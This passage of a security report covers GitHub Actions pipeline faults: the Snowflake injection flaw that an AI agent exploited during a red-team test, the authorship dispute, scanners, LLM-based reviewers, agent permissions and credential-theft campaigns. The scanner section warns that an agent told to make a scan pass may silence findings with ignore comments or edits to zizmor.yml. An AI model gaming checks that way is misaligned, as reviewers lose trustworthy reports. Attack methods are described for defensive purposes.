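Red Agent's first attempt to exploit the fault failed with a syntax error. The agent worked out the cause from the error message, changed its approach and obtained the Jira credential, which gave read access to Snowflake's projects for engineering, security compliance and bug reports. Wiz reported the fault on 23 June. Snowflake restored the safe version the same day and replaced the credential. Its audit logs, which are not public, showed no access by anyone except Wiz.

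The only dispute is about the five-day-old commit that brought the fault onto the main branch, because it listed "Copilot Autofix powered by AI" among its co-authors. Copilot Autofix is a GitHub feature that suggests fixes for problems found by a code scan. Wiz wrote in its findings, published on 17 August, that an AI "autofix" commit had created the fault, and much of the press repeated this.

The Next Web's *GitHub disputes Wiz's claim that Copilot Autofix wrote a Snowflake flaw* describes how reporters at The Hacker News opened the individual commits behind the combined one and found that Copilot's commit had changed a different file. The unsafe edit was in a commit of 25 August 2025, almost ten months before the merge, and GitHub attributes that commit to a named Snowflake engineer.

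Wiz updated its post that evening to describe Copilot as a co-author that had checked the change and missed the fault, and to say it was unclear whether anyone had used AI to write the change. The Register published a correction and changed its headline from one about an AI breaking the code to one about an AI failing to notice the problem.

GitHub also rejects the revised version. After an internal review, it says that a person wrote the contributions that led to the fault and that Copilot Autofix neither reviewed nor contributed to them. The Next Web concludes that GitHub and Wiz cannot both be right.

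They may be talking about different products. In ITPro's *Wiz CTO speaks out amid confusion over Snowflake-GitHub Copilot flaw*, Wiz's technology chief, Ami Luttwak, says that GitHub Advanced Security, GitHub's paid set of scanning tools, scanned the lines and missed the fault. Copilot Autofix normally runs only after a scan raises an alert, so if the scan found nothing in `jira_issue.yml`, Autofix would not have examined the fault. Only GitHub's and Snowflake's logs could confirm this. A scan without findings also gives much weaker assurance than a review that approves a change, and the phrase "reviewed by Copilot" doesn't distinguish between them.

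Both companies have an interest in the outcome. Wiz sells security tools and belongs to Google, and GitHub belongs to Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

At least one public record states Wiz's revised version as fact. OECD's *AI Agent Exploits Vulnerability Missed by GitHub Copilot in Snowflake Repository* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public database of AI incidents, records that Copilot Autofix failed to detect the flaw. GitHub denies this. Counts of AI incidents based on such databases will include this one.

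### How squash merging blurs authorship

Wiz's mistake came from GitHub's "squash" option for merging pull requests, which many projects use. A pull request often contains many commits, made by different people over weeks or months. Squashing combines them into one new commit on the main branch, which keeps the history short.

When GitHub squashes commits into one, it also lists their co-authors at the end of the new commit's message. In the Snowflake case, an engineer had edited `jira_issue.yml` in one commit, and Copilot had co-authored another that changed a different file. After the squash, the main branch held a single commit that changed both files and named Copilot as a co-author. A developer who asks Git which commit last changed the faulty line gets the combined one, and its co-author list seems to apply to every line.

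The original commits usually remain visible on the pull request's page, and The Hacker News found the engineer's edit by reading them. Luttwak later told ITPro, "Just looking at co-authors of the PR is not enough".

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Co-author line on a squashed commit | A tool contributed somewhere in the pull request | Which file or line |
| Co-author line on an original commit | A tool contributed to that commit | Whether a person wrote part of it |
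| "Generated with" note on a pull request | A tool prepared the pull request | What the person asked for or changed later |
| Original commit under a person's name | That person's account recorded the change | Whether an AI assistant suggested the text |
| The agent's session log | What the person requested and what the tool edited | Changes made outside the session |

The fourth row applies to the Snowflake engineer, whose commit might carry no mark even if an assistant had suggested the text. Luttwak said that Copilot did not create the lines, and Wiz wrote in its post that it is unclear whether AI helped. Both can be true, because the engineer could have used another tool that left no trace.

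Squash merging is less of a problem for large datasets of agents' work such as AIDev, which classifies whole pull requests. A co-author line is fair evidence that a tool took part in a pull request, but it doesn't show that the tool wrote a particular line of code.

### What the incident record can show

The table lists the main pipeline incidents and who wrote the faulty part in each. "Not identified" means that the published accounts of the attack don't name an author, though the project's own history might.

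| Incident | Faulty part | Author of the faulty part | Where AI came in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics, December 2024 | Branch name pasted into a command | Not identified | No reported role |
| tj-actions, March 2025 | Action called by a movable tag | Not identified | No reported role |
| Nx, August 2025 | Title pasted into a script, on a privileged trigger | Reportedly Claude Code, with a developer | The malware also used victims' AI tools |
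| Cline, February 2026 | AI agent open to any GitHub user | Cline's maintainers added it; any AI help is unknown | An agent ran inside the workflow |
| Trivy, February 2026 | Outside code run on a privileged trigger | Not identified | An AI-run account, hackerbot-claw, attacked it |
| Snowflake, June 2026 | Title pasted into a script | A Snowflake engineer; any AI help is unknown | An AI agent found and exploited it |
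| Cordyceps scan, June 2026 | Various faults in more than 300 repositories | Not identified | The company that found them sells AI-driven testing |

Nx is the only row with a direct sign that an AI tool wrote the faulty file. If the sign is genuine, the case shows that a coding agent could write a workflow with an injection vulnerability, an owner could approve it, and attackers could exploit it within days. One reported case among seven is not enough to estimate how often this happens, because nobody knows how many safe workflows agents wrote over the same period.

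The rows without an identified author are not evidence that people wrote those files. Investigators want to know how the attacker got in and which credentials to replace, and they can learn both without finding out whether a developer used an AI assistant. Authorship tends to come up only when somebody notices a mark left by an AI tool. This biases the record in two directions, because unmarked AI work goes uncounted while a case labeled as AI attracts headlines whether or not the label is accurate, as Snowflake's did.

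The fault itself also doesn't show that an AI wrote the workflow. Lobačevski (2020), in *GHSL-2020-209*, reported that a workflow in `ww-tech/primrose` that turned GitHub issues into Jira tickets was open to injection through an issue's title. This is nearly the same fault as in the Snowflake case, but it came six years earlier, before GitHub Copilot existed. Another GitHub Security Lab advisory that year concerns a release workflow that built a shell script from an issue's title.

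The size of the damage also had little to do with whether an AI tool or a person wrote the injection flaw. At Nx, it depended on a default setting from before 2023, a publishing workflow that any holder of the token could start, and a key that worked from any computer. At Snowflake, it depended on what a Jira account could read.

Projects could make later cases much easier to judge by including in their post-mortems a link to the commit that introduced the vulnerable line, the name and version of any AI tool the developer used, the exact request given to it, who approved the change, and which scanners had examined it. Nx and Snowflake could each have supplied most of these facts from their own records.

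## Scanning and reviewing an agent-written workflow

A free scanner can check a workflow in under a second and find many of the faults described so far. The reviewer still has to separate real faults from false alarms and look for problems that the scanner's rules don't cover. Language models can help with both tasks, and several studies from 2026 measured how well.

### What zizmor does with a workflow file

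zizmor, a free static scanner for GitHub Actions, examines a workflow file without running it. It parses the YAML into triggers, jobs and steps, applies a set of rules, and prints a finding for each match. Some rules also query GitHub, such as the one that checks whether a pinned commit belongs to the action's own repository, so an offline scan skips them.

| Fault class | zizmor's rules |
|---|---|
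| Workflow injection | `template-injection`, `github-env` |
| Misused privileged trigger | `dangerous-triggers` |
| Excessive permissions | `excessive-permissions`, `github-app` |
| Exposed secret | `artipacked` (a token that the checkout action leaves on the disk), `secrets-outside-env` |
| Unpinned action or package | `unpinned-uses`, `unpinned-images`, `unpinned-tools`, `adhoc-packages` |
| Known vulnerable component | `known-vulnerable-actions` |
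| Unchecked artifact or cache | `cache-poisoning` |
| Faulty condition | `unsound-condition`, `unsound-ternary` |

A workflow file doesn't show whether anyone reviewed an edit, so no scanning rule can find the unreviewed ones. None of the rules that zizmor added between versions 1.19 and 1.29 checks for prompt injection.

For a step that pastes a pull request's title into a script, the output looks roughly like this:

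```text
error[template-injection]: code injection via template expansion
  --> .github/workflows/check.yml:12:33
   |
12 |       - run: echo "Checking ${{ github.event.pull_request.title }}"
   |                                 ^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^ may expand into attacker-controllable code
   |
   = note: audit confidence → High
```

zizmor gives each finding a severity and a level of confidence. A setting called the persona controls how much it reports. The rule `secrets-outside-env`, for example, looks for secrets in jobs that have no environment, but it reports them only under the strictest persona, "auditor", because it raised too many false alarms. A default scan would therefore not suggest the restricted environment that would have stopped the Nx theft.

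The tool can also repair some faults when run with `--fix`. For an injection, it moves the expression into an environment variable, as in the safe versions shown earlier. Someone should run the job after such a repair, because the shell may now print the variable's name instead of its value if the original script had the expression in single quotation marks.

For an unpinned action, zizmor's fix replaces the tag with a hash and adds the full version number as a comment. zizmor no longer offers this fix for references that don't look like versions, such as `main`. It also stopped offering fixes for impostor commits, because a quick replacement could make the problem look smaller than it is. If a workflow has already run such a commit, the maintainers also need to find out what it did.

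An agent told to make the scan pass may silence a finding instead of fixing it. zizmor skips findings marked with an ignore comment in the workflow, and its configuration file, `zizmor.yml`, can switch off a finding or lower a rule's severity. Running zizmor with `--no-ignores` shows all findings. An agent's changes to `zizmor.yml` deserve as much attention as its changes to a workflow.

The scanner is one more outside program in the pipeline. Version 1.27.0 of the scanner zizmor printed to its log any GitHub credentials it had received. A project should pin the scanner's version and give it a read-only token.

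### Nine scanners on the same files

Most of the fault classes in this report come from the ten kinds of weakness described by Fares and colleagues, who also ran nine scanners on the same set of workflows. The first version of their paper, from January 2026, covers 596 workflows from 77 repositories. The revised version covers 2,722 workflows from 388 repositories that belong to large technology companies such as Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, which probably follow stricter practices than most projects.

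Two of the ten classes remain. A runner compatibility weakness is a construct that GitHub's current machines no longer support, which may cause a security check to fail or never run. A hardening gap means the pipeline has no security scan.

| Scanner | Rules | Weakness classes with at least one rule | Median time per file |
|---|---|---|---|
| zizmor | 23 | All ten | 0.11 s |
| poutine | 12 | Seven (not runner compatibility, hardening gaps or unpinned dependencies) | 0.22 s |
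| actionlint | 36 | Control flow, permissions, runner compatibility, injection, secrets | 0.40 s |
| scorecard | 5 | Permissions, hardening gaps, injection, privileged triggers, unpinned dependencies | 0.25 s |
| semgrep | 3 | Injection, privileged triggers | 28.31 s |
| ggshield | 1 | Secrets | 1.03 s |
| frizbee | 1 | Unpinned dependencies | 0.21 s |
| pinny and scharf | 1 each | Unpinned dependencies | Under 0.01 s |

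Zizmor has rules for all ten classes, but in the test it reported nothing for control flow, runner compatibility or known vulnerable components. It may have missed the vulnerable components because it was run offline. Only actionlint found runner compatibility problems, and only poutine found known vulnerable components. Neither found exposed secrets or unpinned dependencies, but zizmor found both. The smallest set of tools whose findings covered all ten classes was therefore actionlint, poutine and zizmor, which together take less than a second per file.

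Fares and colleagues instead recommend actionlint and poutine for every project, then one of the three pinning tools, and finally semgrep for extra injection checks where half a minute per file is acceptable. Zizmor isn't in any of their three levels, presumably because of its false alarms.

Tools that look for the same weakness report very different counts. In the same 2,722 files, scorecard reported 5 injection weaknesses, actionlint 31, poutine 107, semgrep 255 and zizmor 1,778. Zizmor's rule flags almost any expression inside a script, while poutine looks for particular high-risk patterns. Poutine and zizmor reported similar numbers of privileged triggers, 201 and 196, but zizmor flags the trigger itself, while poutine flags it only when a risky step follows.

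To check the scanners' findings, two members of the team labelled 54 of the files by hand and found 448 weaknesses, with at least one in all but four files. Of these weaknesses, 71 were in the seven classes that both zizmor and poutine cover. Zizmor found about 42 of the 71, among roughly 180 findings (23% precision, 59% recall). Poutine found about 8, among 14 findings (57% precision, 11% recall).

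Half of those 71 weaknesses were excessive permissions. Only 14 were injections, in five files, and three were misused triggers, so the sample provides little evidence about the faults that attackers exploited most in 2026. Among the tools with published figures for injection alone, Semgrep did best, with 73% precision and 57% recall.

Unpinned dependencies are much easier to detect. Frizbee found 73% of them with no false reports, and scorecard found 98% with a precision of 89%. Zizmor found only 14%, but this figure is out of date. The tests used scanner versions from around June 2025, when zizmor still accepted tags for GitHub's own actions. Since version 1.20.0, it has required a hash for those too.

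The comparison left out CodeQL, GitHub's code scanner, because part of it is not open source and the team could not run it locally. GitHub made CodeQL's workflow scanning generally available in April 2025, after a preview in which it flagged more than 800,000 potential vulnerabilities in 158,000 repositories (GitHub, 2025). CodeQL missed 420 of the 496 agentic workflow injections that Wang and colleagues confirmed.

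### When the scanner cannot read the file

A scanner can also fail on a valid workflow. In *We hardened zizmor's GitHub Actions static analyzer*, the security firm Trail of Bits describes running zizmor on 41,253 workflow files from 6,612 popular repositories. Zizmor crashed on 45 of the files, about one in 900.

Some of zizmor's problems came from YAML anchors, which let an author define a step once and reuse it elsewhere in the file. GitHub began to support anchors in September 2025. Only 43 of the files used them, but these included workflows from Bitcoin Core and the home automation system Home Assistant. Zizmor rejected other files entirely because they contained values that GitHub accepts but zizmor did not expect, such as a time limit of half a minute. Trail of Bits and zizmor's maintainers have fixed both kinds of bug.

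The run tested whether zizmor works, and Trail of Bits did not count the faults zizmor found. The low crash rate is reassuring, but a reviewer should still confirm that the scan covered the workflow file, because a pull request's page can look the same whether the scan found nothing or never ran.

### What rules do not catch

Scanners are weakest on chains that cross several files, such as those in the Cordyceps scan. Zizmor's `cache-poisoning` rule can flag a release workflow that restores a cache, but whether a stranger can write to that cache depends on the triggers of every other workflow in the repository. Fares and colleagues add that current scanners mostly check only the actions a workflow calls directly, not the actions that those call.

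Whether a scanner catches a condition that is always true depends on the cause. Actionlint found 79 control flow weaknesses in 45 workflows, and poutine found 6 with its rule for expressions that are always true. In those cases, a stray character or line break reveals the fault. A well-formed condition can also let everyone through, like the one in Snowflake's `jira_issue.yml`, which compared an empty value with a bot's name. Recognizing that fault requires knowing which data each event supplies. A condition that admits every past contributor is also valid YAML, and only someone who knows the project can tell whether it is a mistake.

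Zizmor skips steps that can never run, such as those marked `if: false`. This is sensible, but removing that line can activate code that earlier scans skipped.

Scanners also can't determine whether a job needs the permissions it has. Zizmor reports broad permissions, and scorecard reports any workflow that lacks a `permissions` block at the top, including one where an agent has deleted the block. But a job that creates a release needs `contents: write` and one that runs tests doesn't, and a rule that only matches patterns reports both or neither.

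Finally, a scan of the workflow file can't see the repository's settings or a package registry's trust rules.

### Language models as reviewers

Language models can weigh context that is hard to write as a rule. GitHub Security Lab uses them to triage CodeQL's alerts about injection and untrusted checkouts. According to GitHub, false alarms usually occur because the trigger gives the job no special rights, the project has disabled the workflow, the job holds no useful permissions or secrets, no privileged workflow calls the flagged one, or the outside text is harmless, such as a pull request's number.

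The lab turned these causes into separate small tasks. For each alert, the model records the triggers, permissions and secrets, then examines the point where outside text enters, and then looks for other workflows that call this one. It must cite a file and line number for each claim. A last step checks the report for gaps, and a person makes the decision. The lab found about 30 real vulnerabilities this way, mostly with Claude Sonnet 3.5, though that count includes some in JavaScript code. GitHub doesn't say how many alerts the model wrongly dismissed.

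The lab later had models look for problems without starting from a scanner's alerts, and this time GitHub published error rates. In GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities*, models suggested 1,003 possible issues in 40 repositories, then audited their own suggestions and kept 91 after removing duplicates. People checked all 91, rejecting 20 (22%) as false, setting aside 52 (57%) as too minor, and reporting 19 (21%). Most of these repositories were web applications, so the rates may not hold for workflow files. GitHub also warns that a second run on the same code can give entirely different results.

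*LLM-Driven CI/CD Workflow Intelligence for Cyber Systems Engineering* (Shen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest study of workflows, in which a model searched 75,201 pipeline files from popular projects for bad patterns. The model reported 434,769, almost six per file, and 79,036 of them concerned security. Nobody checked the findings by hand, so the study has no accuracy figure or false alarm rate.

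The model's counts also look low where they can be compared. It reported 27,925 unpinned actions, so at most 37% of the files could contain one, while Fares and colleagues found unpinned dependencies in 45 of their 54 hand-labelled workflows (83%). Part of the gap exists because Shen and colleagues included files from other CI services, which don't use actions, but the model probably also missed many unpinned actions.

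Two studies from November 2026 checked models against human labels. *Decision Models for Definition-Driven GitHub Actions Workflow Smell Detection* (Gheyi, Uchôa and colleagues, 2026) gave models the definition of a smell and a workflow, and asked whether the workflow contained the smell. It used a test set of 1,710 definition-workflow pairs, half of which contain the smell. The test set came from *GHA-SmellFix* (Uchôa, Souza and colleagues, 2026), which has some of the same authors and also asked models to repair the smells they found.

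| Study and test set | Reviewer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uchôa and colleagues, 570 pairs | Average of four small models, with detection as a separate step | 93% | 82% |
| Gheyi and colleagues, 1,710 pairs | Jev 1.13, a model that only returns scores | 88% | 73% |
| Gheyi and colleagues, the 1,463 pairs it answered | GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 78% |
| Gheyi and colleagues, 46 older workflows | Jev 1.13 | 72% | 82% |
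| Gheyi and colleagues, the same 46 workflows | A rule-based scanner | 80% | 98% |

In the one direct comparison, the rule-based scanner did better than the models. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 87.8%, against 76.4% for Jev. Its lead was largest on smells that show up in one place, such as a missing time limit. On smells that depend on context, it scored 69.8% and Jev 62.0%, a gap that could be due to chance. The comparison may favour the scanner, because the team could only reconstruct old files by checking that the scanner's output matched its recorded output.

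In real repositories, a larger share of alerts would be false than these tables suggest, because most files don't have most smells. Gheyi and colleagues calculate that if one pair in ten contained the smell and Jev's error rates stayed the same, only 46% of its alerts would be correct.

The models also flipped between 2.8% and 3.6% of their answers after irrelevant edits, such as adding a neutral comment or reordering settings. In one case, adding only a comment raised GPT's score for an unpinned action from 0.03 to 0.76. The explanations need checking too, because GPT-6 Luna wrote that one workflow restricted its token and still answered that the restriction was missing.

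Scanning costs little. Jev checked all 903 workflows in the set for about 22 US cents, taking a median of 0.7 seconds per workflow.

Uchôa and colleagues report more encouraging results on repairs. When a model had correctly spotted a smell, its repair removed that smell cleanly in 92.6% of cases. But the models also made 93 edits to files that didn't have the smell in question, and about half of those edits changed something that affects how the workflow runs. A model that both reviews and repairs can therefore add faults to a file that didn't need fixing.

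The 19 smells in these two studies do not include workflow injection. The smell closest to a misused trigger is a job that acts on issues or pull requests without a check for forks. The four models in the repair study found only 13% to 47% of those cases. All four were small and cheap, and stronger models might do better.

*How Compliant Are GitHub Actions Workflows?* reports similar results with older models. The four models agreed least on permissions, at 33% of cases, and they often reported missing security scans or pins where the workflow didn't need them. The best model was right on 49% of the 295 answers that people had checked, though these came from the disputed cases and so were harder than average.

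### Models reviewing their own work

No published study seems to have tested a model on workflow files that the same model wrote. Uchôa and colleagues came closest. They found only five natural examples of one smell, a deployment that a fork can trigger, so they had Claude Opus 4.8 add it to real workflows and kept 45 after a manual check. Other models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 from the same company, then judged these files. The smaller test had 15 examples of the smell, at least ten of them in files Opus had edited, and the models found 9 to 12 of the 15, depending on the model and set-up.

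This doesn't show whether a model overlooks its own mistakes, because Opus was told to insert a known fault and didn't make one by accident. A model that doesn't recognise a pattern as dangerous while writing may well miss it in review, but a review prompt that names the fault could help the model catch it. Until somebody tests this, a project that uses AI to write and review workflows could use a model from a different developer for the review. This is an easy precaution, though nobody has measured its benefit either.

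### An order of work for one pull request

These results suggest running the easy, automated checks first and saving the reviewer's time for what the tools can't check. No study has timed the steps below, so the table describes the effort each one takes by what the reviewer has to read.

| Step | Cost | What it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Scan the repository | Under a second per file, then sorting the findings | Unpinned references, pasted expressions, broad permissions, components with published flaws |
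| Read the triggers | The lines under `on`, and every `if` | Jobs that a stranger can start, and conditions that admit everyone |
| Read the permissions | The `permissions` lines, the secrets and the repository's settings | Rights the job doesn't use, and a deleted block |
| Trace the handoffs | Every workflow that shares a cache, artifact or trigger with the changed one | Chains across files |
| Ask whether the change is needed | A question to whoever gave the agent its task | Privileges that serve only convenience |

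Scanning the main branch as well shortens the first step, because the reviewer then only has to look at findings that the pull request adds. A project can also tell the agent to run the scanner and fix its findings before opening the pull request. The reviewer's own scan should use `--no-ignores` and run somewhere that the project's approval rules prevent the pull request from changing. It is better to block merges only on severe, high-confidence findings, because people and agents will soon start adding ignore comments if every finding blocks a merge.

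Suppose a maintainer asks an agent to post test coverage on pull requests from forks. The agent adds a workflow that starts on `workflow_run`, downloads the coverage file that the test job saved, and runs a script to post it as a comment.

The scan reports the trigger and two unpinned actions, and an automatic fix pins the actions. The reviewer sees from the trigger that any outsider can start the workflow by opening a pull request, and that it then runs with the project's token. The reviewer also removes `contents: write` from the permissions, because posting a comment doesn't require it.

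The handoff takes longest to review because the reviewer has to check where the coverage file unpacks, what the script does with it, and whether the new workflow saves a cache that the release workflow restores. A language model can help list these connections, as in GitHub Security Lab's method, if it cites a line for each one and the reviewer reads those lines.

The reviewer can better judge whether the change is needed after seeing which rights it requires, though asking first could save all this work. Here, the ordinary test workflow can write the coverage figure to the summary page of its own run, with a read-only token and no second workflow.

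## Deciding who may change and approve pipelines

Reviewing a workflow carefully protects a project only if the workflow can't run first. On GitHub, an edited workflow can run from a branch before anyone reads it, and an account with enough rights can push an edit straight to `main`. Projects can prevent both with rules about who edits workflows, who approves the edits and which jobs wait for approval. Several waves of credential theft in late 2026 showed that these rules need to cover people's accounts as well as agents'.

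### What agents may do by default

GitHub's Copilot agent works in the cloud and submits its changes as pull requests. It can edit workflow files, and GitHub tells maintainers to be especially alert to such edits. But a push from Copilot doesn't start any workflows until someone clicks "Approve and run workflows" on the pull request. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) compares this requirement to how projects treat outside contributors.

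GitHub has required this approval since it released its Copilot agent in 2025. Approval is still the default, but since 13 March 2026 administrators have been able to switch it off, because waiting slows the agent down when it needs test results. GitHub warns that switching it off may let unreviewed code from Copilot gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets.

Copilot can also work without a person starting each task, through what GitHub calls automations. GitHub attributes an automation's pull requests to the person who created the automation, and that person can't approve them.

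Anthropic's Claude can work through a GitHub app, a program that has its own permissions on a repository. The setup guide lists write access to contents, issues and pull requests, but not the separate permission for workflow files. Anthropic's *Security* (2025) does list that permission, among those the app requests for planned features, so maintainers should check which permissions they granted when they installed it. By default, Claude commits to a new branch and a person has to open the pull request. Copilot's approval step doesn't cover these commits, so a workflow that starts on every push runs immediately.

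| | Copilot in the cloud | Claude through its GitHub app | An agent on a developer's computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose rights it uses | Copilot's | The app's | Usually the developer's |
| Can it edit workflow files? | Yes, in a pull request | Only if the app holds the workflows permission | Yes, if the developer's login can |
| Do workflows run on its branch without approval? | No, unless an administrator allows it | Yes | Yes |

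Many developers run agents in the way the last column describes. GitHub then identifies only the developer's account, so a rule written for Copilot or for an app has no effect on these agents.

In June 2026, GitHub introduced the approval step for pull requests that a workflow opens with its own `GITHUB_TOKEN`, according to its *actions Archives* (2026). Before then, those pull requests did not start further workflows.

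### Withholding the right to edit workflows

GitHub requires a separate permission to edit workflow files. In *Control permissions does not allow adding workflow files*, stefanbuck reported that GitHub rejected a push from a job with `contents: write` because the push contained a workflow file. GitHub also rejects such pushes from apps without the workflows permission.

This is the most dependable rule for agents because it needs no attention after setup. It causes little trouble in a project whose pipeline seldom changes. In other projects it can be a nuisance, since the agent can't repair a broken build by itself. The agent can still write the new lines in a comment for a maintainer to commit, but the maintainer then becomes the author of the change, and perhaps nobody else reads it.

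The rule also doesn't cover anything a workflow calls. An agent that can't touch `release.yml` may still be able to change the script that `release.yml` runs, as the attackers did at Nx.

### Required review by named owners

A project can name the people who must approve changes to particular files. It lists them in a file called `CODEOWNERS`, and an administrator then has to switch on required review by code owners for the branch. Without that setting, GitHub asks the owners for a review but doesn't wait for it. The order of the lines matters too:

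```text
# Faulty: the last matching line wins, so all developers own the pipeline
/.github/            @example/release-team
*                    @example/developers

# Safe: the release team owns the workflows and the scripts they run
*                    @example/developers
/.github/            @example/release-team
/scripts/release/    @example/release-team
```

GitHub reads the list from the branch that the pull request targets, so an agent can't remove an owner and avoid that owner's review in the same pull request. Keeping `CODEOWNERS` in the `.github` folder means the release team owns it too. The list should also include any other file that a privileged job executes. Requiring review of `package.json` can be a burden because it changes with every new dependency, so it helps to keep release commands in a separate script.

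Owner review works whether a person or an agent wrote the change, and it brings in someone who knows what the release job can access. It still depends on that person noticing the problem, and an owner apparently approved the faulty Nx workflow. A project with one maintainer may have nobody else to review changes.

The rule also applies only when somebody merges. A workflow that starts on `push` runs from the agent's own branch, with access to any secrets it names, before any owner has seen the pull request. *Protect the repository hosting your GitHub Action* (Houwing, 2026) therefore combines reviewed workflows with rulesets, which are GitHub's sets of rules for branches and tags.

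### Approval before a branch runs anything

Copilot's default closes that gap. Whoever clicks the button should first read the changed scripts as well as the workflow files, because running the tests will execute both.

Holding runs for approval delays every push, and an agent that can't see test results can't correct its own mistakes. People also get used to clicking approve. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026) notes that, for held runs in general, owners still have to decide who reviews them and what evidence to ask for.

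The workflow execution protections from June can replace the approval click with a standing rule that bars an account from starting any workflow. According to GitHub, they can also limit `workflow_dispatch` to maintainers, which would have kept the Nx attackers' token from starting the publishing workflow.

Skipping approval for an agent whose tests need no secrets is reasonable only if the valuable secrets are stored where the agent's branch can't reach them. This is because an edited workflow on that branch can access any secret stored for the whole repository.

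### Protected environments and a second person for releases

An administrator can move the publishing key or cloud identity into a protected environment that allows only jobs from `main`. This takes one change to the settings, applies to every account and branch, and doesn't slow down tests. Of these rules, it gives the most protection for the least work, so a project with time for only one should choose it.

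If the environment also requires approval from a named reviewer, GitHub can prevent people from approving jobs they started themselves. Cheaper GitHub plans have not included required reviewers for private repositories, so a small company should check its plan before relying on this feature.

Package registries can add their own check. npm's staged publishing holds a new version until somebody approves it with a second factor. This protects against a stolen token even when a project's only maintainer is both author and approver. Having a second person approve also protects against the maintainer's own mistakes and a taken-over account. InfoQ (2026) reports that npm also now makes high-impact accounts read-only for 72 hours after they change their email address or use a recovery code.

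Release approval is inconvenient for projects that publish many times a day, and an urgent security fix may have to wait for an approver in another time zone. The approval requirement should also cover trusted publishing, because a job with no stored key can still publish a bad version.

### Written instructions for agents

Many agents read standing instructions from a repository file such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`. A project can use this file to tell agents to start every workflow with `permissions: {}` or to pass outside text through `env`.

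In the infrastructure experiment described earlier, adding the word "secure" to the request helped, but most of the files still had faults. The experiment used older models to write server definitions, and one word is much less guidance than a page of specific rules, so current agents may do better with workflows. Even a much larger improvement would leave faults for a reviewer to find.

Instructions can also do harm. An agent asked to keep workflows minimal may leave out the `permissions` block, and one asked to get a release working may set aside a general rule.

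The most useful instructions have a result that somebody can check. Here is a short example:

```text
After editing anything in .github/, run zizmor on the repository.
Do not add ignore comments or change zizmor.yml.
For each new permission, secret or trigger, give the reason
in the pull request description.
```

The agent's instruction file should have an owner in `CODEOWNERS`, because an edit to it influences every workflow the agent writes afterwards. A project can measure how the file affects its own pipelines by giving an agent the same ten pipeline tasks with and without the file and scanning the results.

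### Which reports describe the same campaign

Between September and November 2026, attackers ran three campaigns that used stolen GitHub credentials to plant workflows that collect secrets. Reports use several names for these campaigns, and some articles appeared weeks after the events they describe.

GhostAction, the oldest of these campaigns, came to light in September 2025, when it stole 3,325 secrets from 817 repositories, according to The Hacker News' *Credential-Stealing GitHub Actions Workflows Planted in Tens of Thousands of Repositories* (2026). GitGuardian found it active again in 772 public repositories from 31 August to 30 September 2026. A much larger wave began on 7 October, and the security company Socket identified more than 500 accounts in it.

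StepSecurity's figure of more than 340 repositories covers just two of those accounts. One belonged to the creator of the game engine pyxel. The other belonged to the original author of Uber's athenadriver and pushed the workflow to 318 repositories in 16 minutes. *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos* (Poireault, 2026) describes the same wave, although it is dated 9 November.

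Gheist overlaps with GhostAction in time but uses different workflows. McCarthy and Ramati, who have tracked it for Wiz since 15 September, explain in *Gheist* (2026) that it puts its workflow on a new branch, prints the repository's secrets to the log in a form GitHub doesn't mask, downloads the log and deletes the run.

The third campaign began on 10 November. The security company Aikido calls it wfx-loot, and StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom* describes the same attack under another name. The attacker opens a harmless-looking pull request to test whether a stolen token can write to the repository, and adds the malicious script only where it can run. Headline figures of tens of thousands of repositories come mostly from counting the test pull requests. *Check your GitHub repos* (Zorz, 2026) reports Aikido's finding that the script had run in more than 1,800 repositories.

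| Campaign | Accounts | Reach | Did the planted code run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GhostAction, October wave | More than 500 | Tens of thousands of repositories | Yes, in affected repositories |
| Gheist | More than 850 | More than 13,500 planted branches | In private repositories; GitHub held every public run that Wiz checked |
| wfx-loot (WFX Phantom) | 4,837 | Test pull requests in 61,764 repositories | Yes, in more than 1,800 |

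Aikido thinks different people are behind the GhostAction and wfx-loot attacks. But accounts hit by GhostAction were significantly more likely to be hit by wfx-loot too, and in more than 100 repositories the wfx-loot attacker put the script into GhostAction's own workflow files. The most likely explanation is that the same stolen credentials pass from one group to another.

### Why the rules should bind every account

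In all three campaigns, the attackers used valid credentials for real developers and bots to push commits, so they needed neither a faulty workflow nor an AI agent. A project that restricted only its labelled agents would have been just as exposed as one with no rules.

The labels are unreliable. StepSecurity traced 173 of the wfx-loot pull requests to tokens that GitHub had issued for 19 users to the app of Fly.io, a hosting company. It found no evidence of a breach at Fly.io. GitHub listed the users as authors, even though the pull requests came through the app. GitHub can also list a user as the author when a coding tool acts on that user's behalf.

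Most of the stolen access seems to have come from developers' computers. The Hacker News (2026) reports that after Megalodon, a similar campaign in May, the security firm Hudson Rock matched 331 of 978 affected usernames to machines infected with credential-stealing software. Wiz traced some of Gheist's credentials to the same kind of malware and others to earlier attacks such as the Trivy compromise.

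The table assesses each rule against an attacker who has a developer's token. If no victim is known to have used a rule, the answer is an inference from how the attacks worked.

| Rule | Effect on the attacker |
|---|---|
| Agents may not edit workflows | None, because the token belongs to a person |
| Required automated checks on `main` | Little, because the wfx-loot script can fake passing results |
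| Required owner review on `main`, with no exceptions | Blocks direct pushes to `main`, but not new branches |
| Approval before a run starts | Stops the planted code, if the approval needs more than the token |
| Secrets in an environment restricted to `main` | Keeps them from workflows on new branches |
| Separate approval for each release | Stops a tampered version before users get it |

No single row of the table is enough. Gheist worked from new branches, which review on `main` doesn't cover. It also requested the secrets of every environment it found, so environments without conditions didn't protect theirs. The GhostAction workflow was committed directly to default branches. The wfx-loot attacker used existing workflows, new ones on temporary branches, and ordinary shell scripts that a pipeline already ran. In two cases, automatic publishing then put the script into a public package,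 one for PHP and one for Go. Requiring approval for releases would have given someone a chance to notice the script before it was published.

Exceptions for administrators undermine the rules. About five in six of the wfx-loot test pull requests were in repositories that the compromised account owned. An owner's token may be able to switch off a repository's protections, so it is safer to have a few people with separate accounts set rules for the whole organisation. Zanki (2026), in *Hardening GitHub Actions Against Insider Threats*, treats stolen credentials as an insider threat for much the same reason.

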